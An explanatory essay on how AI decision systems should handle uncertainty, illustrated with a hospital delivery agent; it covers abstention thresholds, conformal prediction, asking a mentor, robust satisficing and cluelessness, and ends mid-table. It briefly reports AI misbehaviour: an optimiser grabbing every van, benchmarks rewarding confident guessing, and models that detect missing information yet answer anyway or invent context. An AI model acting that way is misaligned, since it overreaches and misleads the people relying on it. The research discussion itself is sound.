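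This is a particular danger when the agent's utility has a cap. Such an agent gains nothing from a second delivery, but it always gains something from being more certain of the first, so it is still a maximiser. Asking for at least a 95 per cent chance of delivery, instead of certainty, removes that incentive, but it still allows the agent to book every van, since that plan also meets the target. Adding an upper limit of 97 per cent doesn't rule out the plan either. If booking every van makes success virtually certain, the agent can do that 96 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, which keeps its overall chance of success within the range.

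A quantilizer addresses the objection through its base distribution, which gives little probability to booking every van in the city because hospital staff hardly ever do that. Dima and colleagues address it with separate safety criteria. One compares the agent's actions with a default policy, which the agent might have learned by watching people do similar tasks. Another, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings from a given position if it malfunctioned or tried to. An agent that controlled every van would score badly on both.

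These criteria are proxy scores too, and each may omit something important, so Dima and colleagues recommend choosing an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions that appear safer, rather than choosing the one that scores best. A random choice is unlikely to be the one action that exploits a flaw in the criteria.

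## The case against committing to a single response

Limiting how hard a system optimises makes disasters rarer, but a system with a single-response policy must still choose one plan, even when it doesn't know the fact that determines whether the plan will work. Critics of such policies think the system should sometimes offer several responses, abstain or ask a question instead.

The main argument against committing to a single response is that a forced answer looks the same whether or not the system had the facts it needed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who writes that her dog's prescription is for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. A system that replies "50 mg" has assumed that the dog weighs 10 kg, but the owner sees only the dose.

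Suppose the dog weighs either 10 kg or 30 kg. Any fixed dose is wrong for one of these weights. Picking between the two doses at random guarantees at most a 50 per cent chance of being right, and with m possible weights that all need different doses, the best guarantee is 1/m. The system can avoid this problem by asking for the weight.

The argument fails if one response is acceptable whatever the missing fact turns out to be. Plan D's insulated boxes keep the medicine cold whether or not the depot's refrigeration works, so the hospital's system can commit to plan D without knowing anything about the depot. Abstaining or asking is useful when the unknown fact changes which responses are acceptable.

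*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why a system may not notice such a gap. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings, which a careful reader can find in the wording. An underspecified request, like the dog owner's, is clear but omits something needed to answer it. The wording doesn't indicate what is missing, and the person asking rarely knows what the system lacks, so a model can fill the gap with an assumed value and answer confidently.

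### When confidence is too low to answer

Engineers have long let pattern-recognition systems reject cases they can't classify. C. K. Chow described the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that his model assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to abstaining, and that the system should abstain whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of diagnosing tumours, where a wrong diagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable one requires expertise.

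Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule of this kind for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the system's answer is correct with probability p, answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

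Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p > t

With t at 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A system that is 80 per cent confident should abstain, because answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. At 95 per cent confidence, it should answer, for an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. (Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.)

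Most tests in effect set t at zero, so a wrong answer loses no points and even a wild guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who optimise for these tests are training their models to guess. They want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions, because without one, no single balance between answering and avoiding errors is best.

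The rule works well only if the system estimates p accurately. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. If the hospital's system is 95 per cent sure of a plan because its model omits refrigeration, the rule permits it to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory, which does not count an answer as an error if it is wrong only because of context missing from the prompt. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

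### How conformal prediction chooses a set of responses

Conformal prediction, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues, returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It doesn't need accurate probabilities to do this.

Suppose that on any night exactly one of five suppliers has the medicine in stock, and the system estimates a probability for each. The method works as follows:

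1. Collect 99 past nights on which the hospital found out which supplier had the medicine. These are the calibration examples, and the system must not have trained on them.
2. For each night, note the probability that the system gave to the supplier that turned out to be right.
3. Rank the 99 figures from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In general, with n examples and a tolerated error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
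4. Tonight, return every supplier whose probability is at least as high as the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.25 and the system gives the suppliers probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, it returns the first two. On a night when it gives one supplier 0.92, it returns only that one.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 nights by the probability the system gave to the right supplier. Nobody yet knows which supplier is right tonight, but if tonight is the same sort of night as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the top 90, and whenever it is, the right supplier's probability reaches the cut-off. This holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, although a poor system will usually have to return more suppliers.

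The promised 90 per cent is an average over all nights. If power cuts happen on one night in ten, the set could contain the right supplier on 95 per cent of ordinary nights and only 45 per cent of nights with a power cut, and the average would still be 90 per cent.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the nights when the system returns one supplier. Suppose it returns one supplier on 60 nights out of 100 and several on the other 40. If all ten misses fall on the single-supplier nights, those answers are right only 50 times out of 60, or 83 per cent of the time. A hospital that acts automatically whenever the set contains one supplier would need to check accuracy on those nights separately.

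The guarantee can fail altogether when new cases differ from the calibration examples. If the 99 nights were all in summer and there is a snowstorm tonight, the system may be confident in a supplier whose road is closed. Tonight's figure is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured a similar failure with a different calibration method. He calibrated small language models' confidence on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and tested them on PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. He had the models answer only when their adjusted confidence exceeded 75 per cent. On average, they answered 29 per cent of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When he calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the models were too cautious instead.

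Language models also have no fixed list of possible responses, so the set has to come from sampling. A system can draw responses until some measure of the set, such as its highest score, passes a cut-off. People set the cut-off by marking which responses to past prompts were acceptable. Sampling can't produce an acceptable response to a prompt that the model always gets wrong. If such prompts make up 20 per cent of the total, no cut-off can ensure that the set contains an acceptable response for 90 per cent of prompts.

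Calibration can also determine when a model should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues cite *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) as an example of abstention based on self-consistency, or how well a model's answers to the same question agree. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that consistent, systematic errors can escape such checks. For example, a model that always assumes a dog weighs 10 kg will recommend 50 mg every time.

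### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Most learning algorithms learn by trial and error, which is unacceptable when one mistake can do permanent harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor instead. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

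They assume that lessons carry over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is therefore nearly as safe as asking again.

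That assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of its decisions, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 decisions and is wrong on about half of them. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average, so after 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has only about a one in 77,000 chance of having avoided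 catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues' positive result adds two conditions. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must not be too flexible. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of choices a class can reproduce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be concentrated too heavily in a small region. The agent mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. With this method, both the agent's regret and the share of decisions on which it asks approach zero.

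The share of decisions that need a question may approach zero very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on that share after T decisions is roughly proportional to T<sup>−1/(4n+2)</sup>. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions bring the bound down to 10 per cent when n is 1, but only to about 72 per cent when n is 10. A description of a hospital delivery could easily need more than ten numbers. The actual share may be lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

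Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine help from a mentor with caution about events that have never happened. Their agent starts with a collection of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable models until together they account for more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 per cent.
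2. Find the policy whose worst expected reward under any of those models is highest.
3. Ask the mentor to act if every policy has a worst case of zero, or if the mentor might do much better than that policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event E for the first time, even if nobody has described E or told the agent that it is bad. The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

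1 − (1 − β)/w<sub>E</sub>

where w<sub>E</sub> is the initial probability of a model that matches reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has never happened, no observation can count against that model compared with the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w<sub>E</sub> is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee needs β to be 99.999999 per cent. The theorem assumes that the collection includes the true model and its corresponding model for E, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical to compute only when the collection of models is very simple. Their guarantee also ends once the event has happened, so it does not protect a hospital that has already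 lost a load to warm storage from losing another in the same way.

### How well language models abstain and ask

Whatever the theory recommends, a system has to notice that it lacks information and act accordingly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Another model judged whether each response abstained, which included stating uncertainty or pointing out the missing information. On a sample, its judgments matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

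Models' abstention rates on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100 per cent on one dataset to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing context. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary refusals.

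The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old, but later work has found similar problems. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models do well on solvable questions but abstain poorly on underspecified ones. Reinforcement learning made models detect missing information and abstain more often, but they still sometimes detected the gap and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate this in their answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the harm from reasoning training can be avoided.

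A model can abstain often without weighing its confidence against the penalty for an error. Moon tested this with 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a scoring rule equivalent to the one above. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

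Moon also trained one model to follow thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1 per cent of questions, but it answered more than 90 per cent when he also asked it to keep its reply to a few words. A hospital that reworded its instructions could unintentionally make its system far less cautious.

Larger models respond to the threshold more sensibly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code. As Moon summarises the results, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored worse than a model that always abstained.

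Asking the right question is also difficult. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, whereas *LHAW* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks with missing details, found that some asked too much and others too little. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of their trials. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26 per cent of trials and in 48 per cent of failed ones, though the harder tasks may have needed more questions. A language model made these classifications, so the exact figures are uncertain.

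In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tried to separate noticing that information is missing from using it once it is supplied. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect questions that lacked needed information. Given one answerable and one unanswerable mathematics question, the probes ranked the pair correctly between 77 and 97 per cent of the time. The team then used a probe to decide when a model should ask a simulated user for clarification, in a benchmark of 423 conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the success score was within 0.08 of what perfect detection would have achieved. Yet across four models the method didn't reliably beat letting the model answer without asking, mostly because the models used the clarifications badly.

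### What several responses or a question can cost

Defenders of single responses can accept all the mathematics above and still object that it usually treats abstaining as free. Let a good answer earn 1 point, an error lose k points and abstaining lose d points. Answering is then better when p − (1 − p)k > −d, which gives

p > (k − d)/(k + 1)

With k at 9 and d at 0, the threshold is 90 per cent, as before. If waiting loses 4 points, d is 4 and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Declining to choose leaves the ward without medicine, and if that harms patients as much as spoiled medicine does, d equals k and the system should send any plan with a chance of working.

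Questions also take up people's attention. If the hospital's AI system makes 500 decisions a day and asks a pharmacist about a tenth of them, she will need more than four hours a day to answer at five minutes per question. She may start approving whatever the system suggests, and the policy would then be a slower version of always giving a single response.

Offering several responses moves the decision to someone who may choose badly. Suppose the system's best single plan works 80 per cent of the time, while a list of three contains a working plan 95 per cent of the time. If the user picks a working plan from 70 per cent of the lists that contain one, the list succeeds only 66.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.70). To match the single plan, the user would have to choose correctly from just over 84 per cent of those lists, and comparing the options also takes time.

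The helper may also lack the missing fact. If nobody has told the pharmacist that the depot's refrigeration is out, asking her to approve the plan adds delay and perhaps false confidence. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. In their design, the mentor chooses actions only when the agent asks, and the agent's pessimism protects against disasters. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is also relative to the mentor. They say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use a system without one.

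These objections are strongest for frequent, reversible decisions, where an error causes little more trouble than a question would. They are weaker when an error would be serious and someone can quickly supply the missing fact.

### Asking and deferring in the hospital example

The hospital can work out how much a telephone call to the depot is worth. As before, plan A is worth 90 or 0, depending on the depot's refrigeration, and plan D is worth 66 either way, so plan D is the best single choice if the depot fails on 30 per cent of days. After a call, the system can choose plan A when the refrigeration works and plan D when it doesn't, for an average of

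0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 66 = 82.8

The call is worth making if the delay lowers the score by less than 16.8 points. If calls to the depot get through only half the time, the call adds 8.4 points. If the depot fails on only 10 per cent of days, plan A is the best single choice, at 81 points, and a call that always gets through adds 6.6.

Calling to check the refrigeration can make sense even if the failure rate is unknown. Without a call, the max-min rule chooses plan D, and the hospital gets 66. Calling first would get it 90 if the refrigeration works and at least 66 otherwise, minus any loss from the delay. The call should go to someone at the depot who can read the thermometer, since the pharmacist probably doesn't know whether the refrigeration works either.

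None of this helps a system whose model omits refrigeration, because it calculates that plan A is certain to be worth 90 and that a call is worth nothing. Offering several plans could still help. A pharmacist who has heard about the outage would choose plan D if it were listed, even though the system couldn't explain why it was better. But the system would have to choose plans that differ from one another, because the three with the highest proxy scores might all use the same cheap depot, and then none would work.

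The hospital can limit the harm from waiting by setting a deadline and a fallback in advance. The system could call the depot, show the pharmacist one refrigerated plan and one insulated plan, and send the insulated boxes if nobody replies within 20 minutes. It would still eventually commit to one response, but people could correct it first, and the ward would get its medicine even if they were too busy to reply. The fallback is safe only if the hospital has made sure beforehand that the boxes stay cold for the whole journey.

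## Which unknown variables a decision rule can allow for

Tomorrow's temperature is unknown, and it affects whether insulated boxes stay cold for a whole journey. The hospital's system has a forecast, though, and can calculate how wrong that forecast could be before the medicine spoils. It can't do this for a variable that its model leaves out. If the model ignores refrigeration at a depot, a rule that protects the medicine against a bad forecast may not protect it against refrigeration problems there.

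### How much error a plan can tolerate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method for choosing when estimates are poor and probabilities are missing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) calls the rule *robust satisficing*. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that produces such an outcome under the widest range of circumstances.

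Suppose the hospital has two kinds of insulated box. The thin boxes hold a lot of ice. If the forecast is right, they will arrive with 10 hours of cooling left, but they lose 2 hours for every degree by which the day is hotter than forecast. The thick boxes hold less ice and will arrive with 8 hours left, but they lose only half an hour per degree. For each kind,

tolerated error = (hours left if the forecast is right − hours required) / hours lost per degree

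If the ward needs 6 hours of cooling, the thin boxes can tolerate a forecast error of (10 − 6)/2 = 2 degrees and the thick boxes can tolerate (8 − 6)/0.5 = 4 degrees, so the hospital should use the thick boxes. If the ward needs 9 hours, the thin boxes can tolerate half a degree, while the thick boxes fail even with a perfect forecast. The better choice changes at a requirement of 7 hours 20 minutes, where both kinds can tolerate 1⅓ degrees.

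The max-min rule is also based on bad cases, but it requires a limit on how hot the day could be. If the day could be at most 1 degree hotter than forecast, the thin boxes have the better worst case, with 8 hours against 7.5. If it could be up to 4 degrees hotter, the thick boxes have the better worst case, with 6 hours against 2. Robust satisficing requires a target instead of a limit. That suits the hospital, because the pharmacist may not know how hot it could get but does know how long the ward's refrigerator will be out of use.

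In this example, the rule also works without probabilities. When the requirement is 6 hours, the thick boxes succeed on every day that the thin ones do and on some hotter days too, so they are at least as likely to succeed, however likely the different temperatures are.

That works because both kinds of box depend on the same variable. Suppose instead that one plan tolerates an error of 4 degrees in the temperature and another tolerates an error of 90 minutes in the traffic forecast. To say which is more robust, someone has to decide how many minutes of traffic equal a degree of heat. The natural way to decide is to ask which error is more likely, but the hospital turned to this method because it couldn't answer such questions.

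### When the estimate is badly wrong

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap decision theory considers only errors around a single estimate, although people use it when that estimate may be badly wrong. An option can look robust near the estimate and do poorly almost everywhere else.

Suppose the forecast is 20°C, the true temperature could be anything from 20°C to 40°C, and the ward needs 6 hours of cooling. The hospital could also use a van with a cooling unit that switches on at 25°C. The medicine stays cold enough without the unit up to 21°C and with it from 25°C upwards, but arrives too warm at temperatures in between. The rule selects the thick boxes because they can handle a forecast error of up to 4 degrees, compared with 1 degree for the van. It does so even though the van works over 16 of the 20 degrees in the possible range and the boxes over only 4.

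Defenders of robust satisficing can reply that forecasts are rarely arbitrary. If forecasts are usually within 2 or 3 degrees, the temperatures near the estimate matter most and the thick boxes are the right choice. This reply is good for weather, but it relies on a record of past errors. Without one, the hospital has no reason to think the true value is close to the estimate.

They can also reply that the tolerated error is useful even when it is small. If the most robust plan tolerates an error of 4 degrees and forecasts have been wrong by 10, the hospital knows that it needs a better plan. The system can also repeat the calculation from several starting points. Starting from 20°C, 27°C and 34°C would have shown that the van works on hot days and the boxes don't. But this amounts to testing plans across the whole range, which is a different method.

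### Testing plans against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed such a method around the turn of the millennium and called it Robust Decision Making. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate it with a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. The study went roughly as follows:

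1. Build a model, here a simulation of an economy in which many different agents decide how to use energy.
2. Give each uncertain quantity a plausible range. The possible combinations were too numerous to test, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to stand for the rest.
3. Find the quantities that matter most to the decision, here five, and vary those while holding the others at their averages.
4. In each resulting scenario, calculate every policy's regret, which here means how far it falls short of the best policy in that scenario.
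5. Search the full range for cases that overturn the result, and revise the policies or the scenarios if there are any.

Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies brought increasing returns as their use grew or people could learn about them by adopting them.

The last step partly answers Sniedovich, since it searches for failures far from any estimate. But a plan can have low regret and still give an unacceptable result. If every plan spoils the medicine on a 40°C day, they all have zero regret on that day.

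### Is robust satisficing a sound rule?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing as a rule for making the final choice. One is that measuring robustness may bring back the probabilities that the chooser was supposed to lack. Suppose the system tests two plans in 100 scenarios, and the thick boxes succeed in 70 and the van in 60. Choosing the boxes for their higher total gives every scenario equal weight, much as if each had a probability of 1 per cent. If the programmer had split one kind of road closure into 30 variants instead of 10, the van might have had the higher total. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this challenge may be answerable. It is answerable for the choice between thick and thin boxes, because one option succeeds whenever the other does, so no weights are needed.

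Their other challenge is that even if a chooser should care about robustness, it isn't obvious why the standard should be "good enough" rather than strong performance across the scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Here the scenarios serve as the voters, and a plan gets one approval for each scenario in which it would be satisfactory.

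A known advantage of approval voting is that similar candidates don't split the vote. Suppose two nearly identical depot plans are each the best plan in three scenarios out of ten, and the insulated boxes are best in four. The boxes win if we choose the option that is best in the most scenarios. But if someone deletes one of the depot plans as a duplicate, the other is best in six scenarios and wins instead. Suppose also that each depot plan is good enough in six scenarios and the boxes are good enough in nine. If we choose the option that is good enough in the most scenarios, the boxes win whether or not the duplicate is deleted.

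The usual objection to thresholds still applies despite the analogy. If the required score is 70, a plan that scores 71 in all ten scenarios ranks above one that scores 95 in nine and 69 in the tenth. That ranking makes sense if any score under 70 means spoiled medicine, but not if 70 is only a convenient round number.

This assumes that the scenarios include the variable that matters. Robust Decision Making can help people notice a missing one, because analysts expect users to add new information and propose new strategies during the analysis. For example, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how a preliminary analysis in flood planning can suggest wall designs that nobody had considered.

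Mogensen and Thorstad mention an argument that options which do well in every listed scenario are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unlisted ones, but they aren't sure whether they accept it. The argument seems right for some surprises. Boxes with hours of spare cooling for a hot day would also survive an unexpected traffic jam, because heat and delay do the same damage. The spare cooling wouldn't help if the supplier had sent the wrong drug. The argument therefore holds only when the unlisted problem harms the load in much the same way as a listed one.

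### Heuristics for people who can't foresee most consequences

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) considers a much more extreme case of ignorance. For example, getting up early might make someone more productive, and their work might influence a student who later holds political power. Some philosophers argue that far-off effects like these account for most of the expected value of most choices. But people rarely know whether the effects are good or bad, let alone how large they are. It is therefore unclear how anyone could rationally choose even when to get up, and trying to work it out would take years.

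Thorstad and Mogensen reject several ways of choosing when an action's distant effects are unknown. Gathering more evidence takes more effort, and its own distant effects are just as unknown. Assigning exact probabilities makes the choice depend on differences that nobody can judge, such as whether getting up early has a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of preventing a catastrophe or getting up late has a 10<sup>−14</sup> chance. A person could instead use a set of probability assignments that fit the evidence. But almost everything would be permissible, even spending the day poisoning pigeons, if an option only had to be best under one assignment, and almost nothing would be permissible if it had to be best under all of them.

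Their own solution is to ask how a person should decide instead of which option is best. As with the traveller looking for a hotel, the two questions can have different answers. The right procedure may be fairly clear even when nobody can tell which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-term effects of projects meant to shape the distant future. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide or, failing that, compare a few options quickly. Someone deciding whether to get up should think briefly about the day ahead.

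Two common justifications for heuristics support these judgments. Heuristics save effort, and they can predict better than complicated models. How much effort is worth spending depends on what resources the procedure requires, how predictable the effects are and how much is at stake. A complicated model is more likely to predict worse than a heuristic when it has more variables, more extra assumptions or more error in its estimated inputs, and when nobody can test it against real outcomes.

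Thorstad and Mogensen limit their conclusion to how to decide, and they accept that how to act remains much less clear. They don't claim that ignoring information is always better, and they think people with substantial resources can probably do better with detailed models of the far future. They also don't show that getting up after brief thought leads to better consequences overall.

The difficulty of testing models also counts against the heuristics. If nobody has observed the effects of early rising on the distant future, nobody can show that either a complicated model or a simple rule predicts them well. The hospital can test both, because staff learn within a day whether a load arrived cold. The advice to match effort to stakes also applies to the hospital, so the system can choose a supplier of printer paper in seconds and spend its hour on the medicine.

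### The argument that unawareness leaves no reason to choose

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on unawareness, argues that no procedure can get round this kind of ignorance. He includes outcomes that people can name but can't picture in enough detail to evaluate, as well as those that nobody has thought of. His argument concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live:

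1. Such a person is justified in preferring one option for its consequences only if they have grounds to expect that it would have the higher expected value if someone could work out all the consequences of both.
2. If their understanding of those consequences is vague enough, they have no grounds to expect either option to come out higher, or to expect the two to be equal.
3. Their understanding of all the consequences for everyone is that vague, for any pair of options.

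They therefore have no reason of this kind to prefer one option to another. They may still have other reasons, such as a duty to be honest or care for the people around them.

The second step depends on how to compare options when choosing any single probability would be arbitrary. If the evidence fits any failure rate for the depot's refrigeration from 5 to 50 per cent, plan A's expected value ranges from 85.5 down to 45, while plan D's is 66 at every rate. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability that fits the evidence, so neither plan is better than the other.

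They aren't equal either. If they were, a discount worth 1 point would make plan A the better choice. But the discount only shifts plan A's range to 46 to 86.5, which still includes 66.

DiGiovanni argues against Thorstad and Mogensen that a heuristic's recommendation is no reason to expect better consequences unless there is evidence that the heuristic tracks those consequences. Thorstad and Mogensen can answer that they were asking how to decide. That answer may show that a person who uses a heuristic isn't irrational, but someone who wants to do good also wants some reason to think they are doing it.

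Critics say that the argument applies to everything, which would make it absurd. For example, a sandwich could be dangerous for a reason nobody has thought of, and no one can measure what their own model omits. DiGiovanni replies that people understand how sandwiches affect bodies and have eaten a great many of them safely. He thinks people have neither kind of knowledge about how their actions affect the whole future.

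A calculation supports him on the difference in degree. Suppose the hospital's model omits refrigeration, so that plan A appears to be worth 90 and plan D 66, and let u be the probability that something unlisted decides the outcome. If unlisted outcomes are worth anything from 0 to 100, plan A is better in every case only if its worst value is above plan D's best:

90(1 − u) > 66(1 − u) + 100u

This holds when u is below 24/124, or about 19 per cent. If unlisted outcomes could be worth anything from −10,000 to 10,000, u would have to be below about 0.12 per cent. Both the chance of surprise and the size of its effects matter, so an AI system can still make choices about an ordinary delivery despite a good deal of unawareness that would make comparing distant futures hopeless.

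The critics still have a point, because the hospital needs a figure for u and can't get one from its model. If the system sets u at 5 per cent when the real failure rate is 30 per cent, it will choose plan A with complete confidence.

### Cancelling out, worst cases and coin tosses

A chooser can't always go by the known effects and assume that the unknown ones, being as likely to be good as bad, cancel out. Many people first reply to DiGiovanni with this assumption, but Thorstad and Mogensen had already rejected it as a general answer. People usually have some evidence about distant effects, pointing in several directions, and it would be a striking coincidence if it balanced exactly. The hospital has even less reason to expect a balance. If depots are cheap because they save on equipment, the effects its score leaves out will mostly count against the cheapest plans.

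*From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026) proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead of requiring one option to win in every scenario. This is close to the max-min rule, and it settles more choices. With a failure rate anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, plan D comes out ahead, because a worst case of 66 is better than one of 45. But by the essay's own account, the worst case is only the worst one that somebody has imagined. The method also still ends in a tie on DiGiovanni's example, whether to pause AI development.

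Elliott Thornley's reply uses chance. In a delivery version of his example, exactly one of two roads is open, and nobody has any idea which. The hospital can send 100 boxes by the north road, send 100 by the south road, or give a single box to a motorcyclist who is certain to arrive. Suppose the evidence fits any probability from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent that the north road is open. The motorcyclist delivers more on average than the north road if that probability is below 1 per cent, and more than the south road if it is above 99 per cent. So on DiGiovanni's rule, neither road is better than the motorcyclist.

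Now let the hospital toss a coin to choose the road. If p is the probability that the north road is open, the expected number of boxes is

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. The coin toss therefore beats the motorcyclist under every probability, even though neither road does.

Thornley shows that this generalises. If an option isn't the best under any probability assignment that fits the evidence, some random mixture of other options beats it under all of them. He recommends choosing an option that is the single best under at least one such assignment. In practice, that means picking an assignment that fits the evidence and taking the best option under it, which is close to what DiGiovanni's critics wanted.

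This only works if the hospital commits to the coin's result before tossing it. Otherwise, once the coin has selected the north road, the hospital is again comparing that road with the motorcyclist, and by DiGiovanni's rule it has no reason to prefer the road. A bigger problem for a system with an incomplete model is that randomising protects against not knowing the probabilities of the listed outcomes, but not against an outcome missing from the list. The figure of 50 assumes that one road is open. If a flood has closed both and the model doesn't include floods, nothing will be delivered whichever road the coin selects, while the motorcyclist may still get through.

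Thornley's essay won a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself judged the 76 entries. According to the announcement, the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they did not award the largest prize.

### A simulation of agents that can learn

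*The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry, tested the argument with simulated agents. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code, and the person who posted it says they reproduced the results. The essay hasn't been peer reviewed, but its models are simple enough to check by hand.

In the main simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each, it can try one of ten projects or do nothing, which is worth zero. The projects' true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of them do harm. After each try, the agent sees a noisy measurement of that project's value. The essay compared three main agents over 300 runs:

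| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses one set of starting probabilities and Thompson sampling | about 661 |
| Free-picking | Uses many sets of starting probabilities, and picks at random among the options that no other option clearly beats | about 670 |
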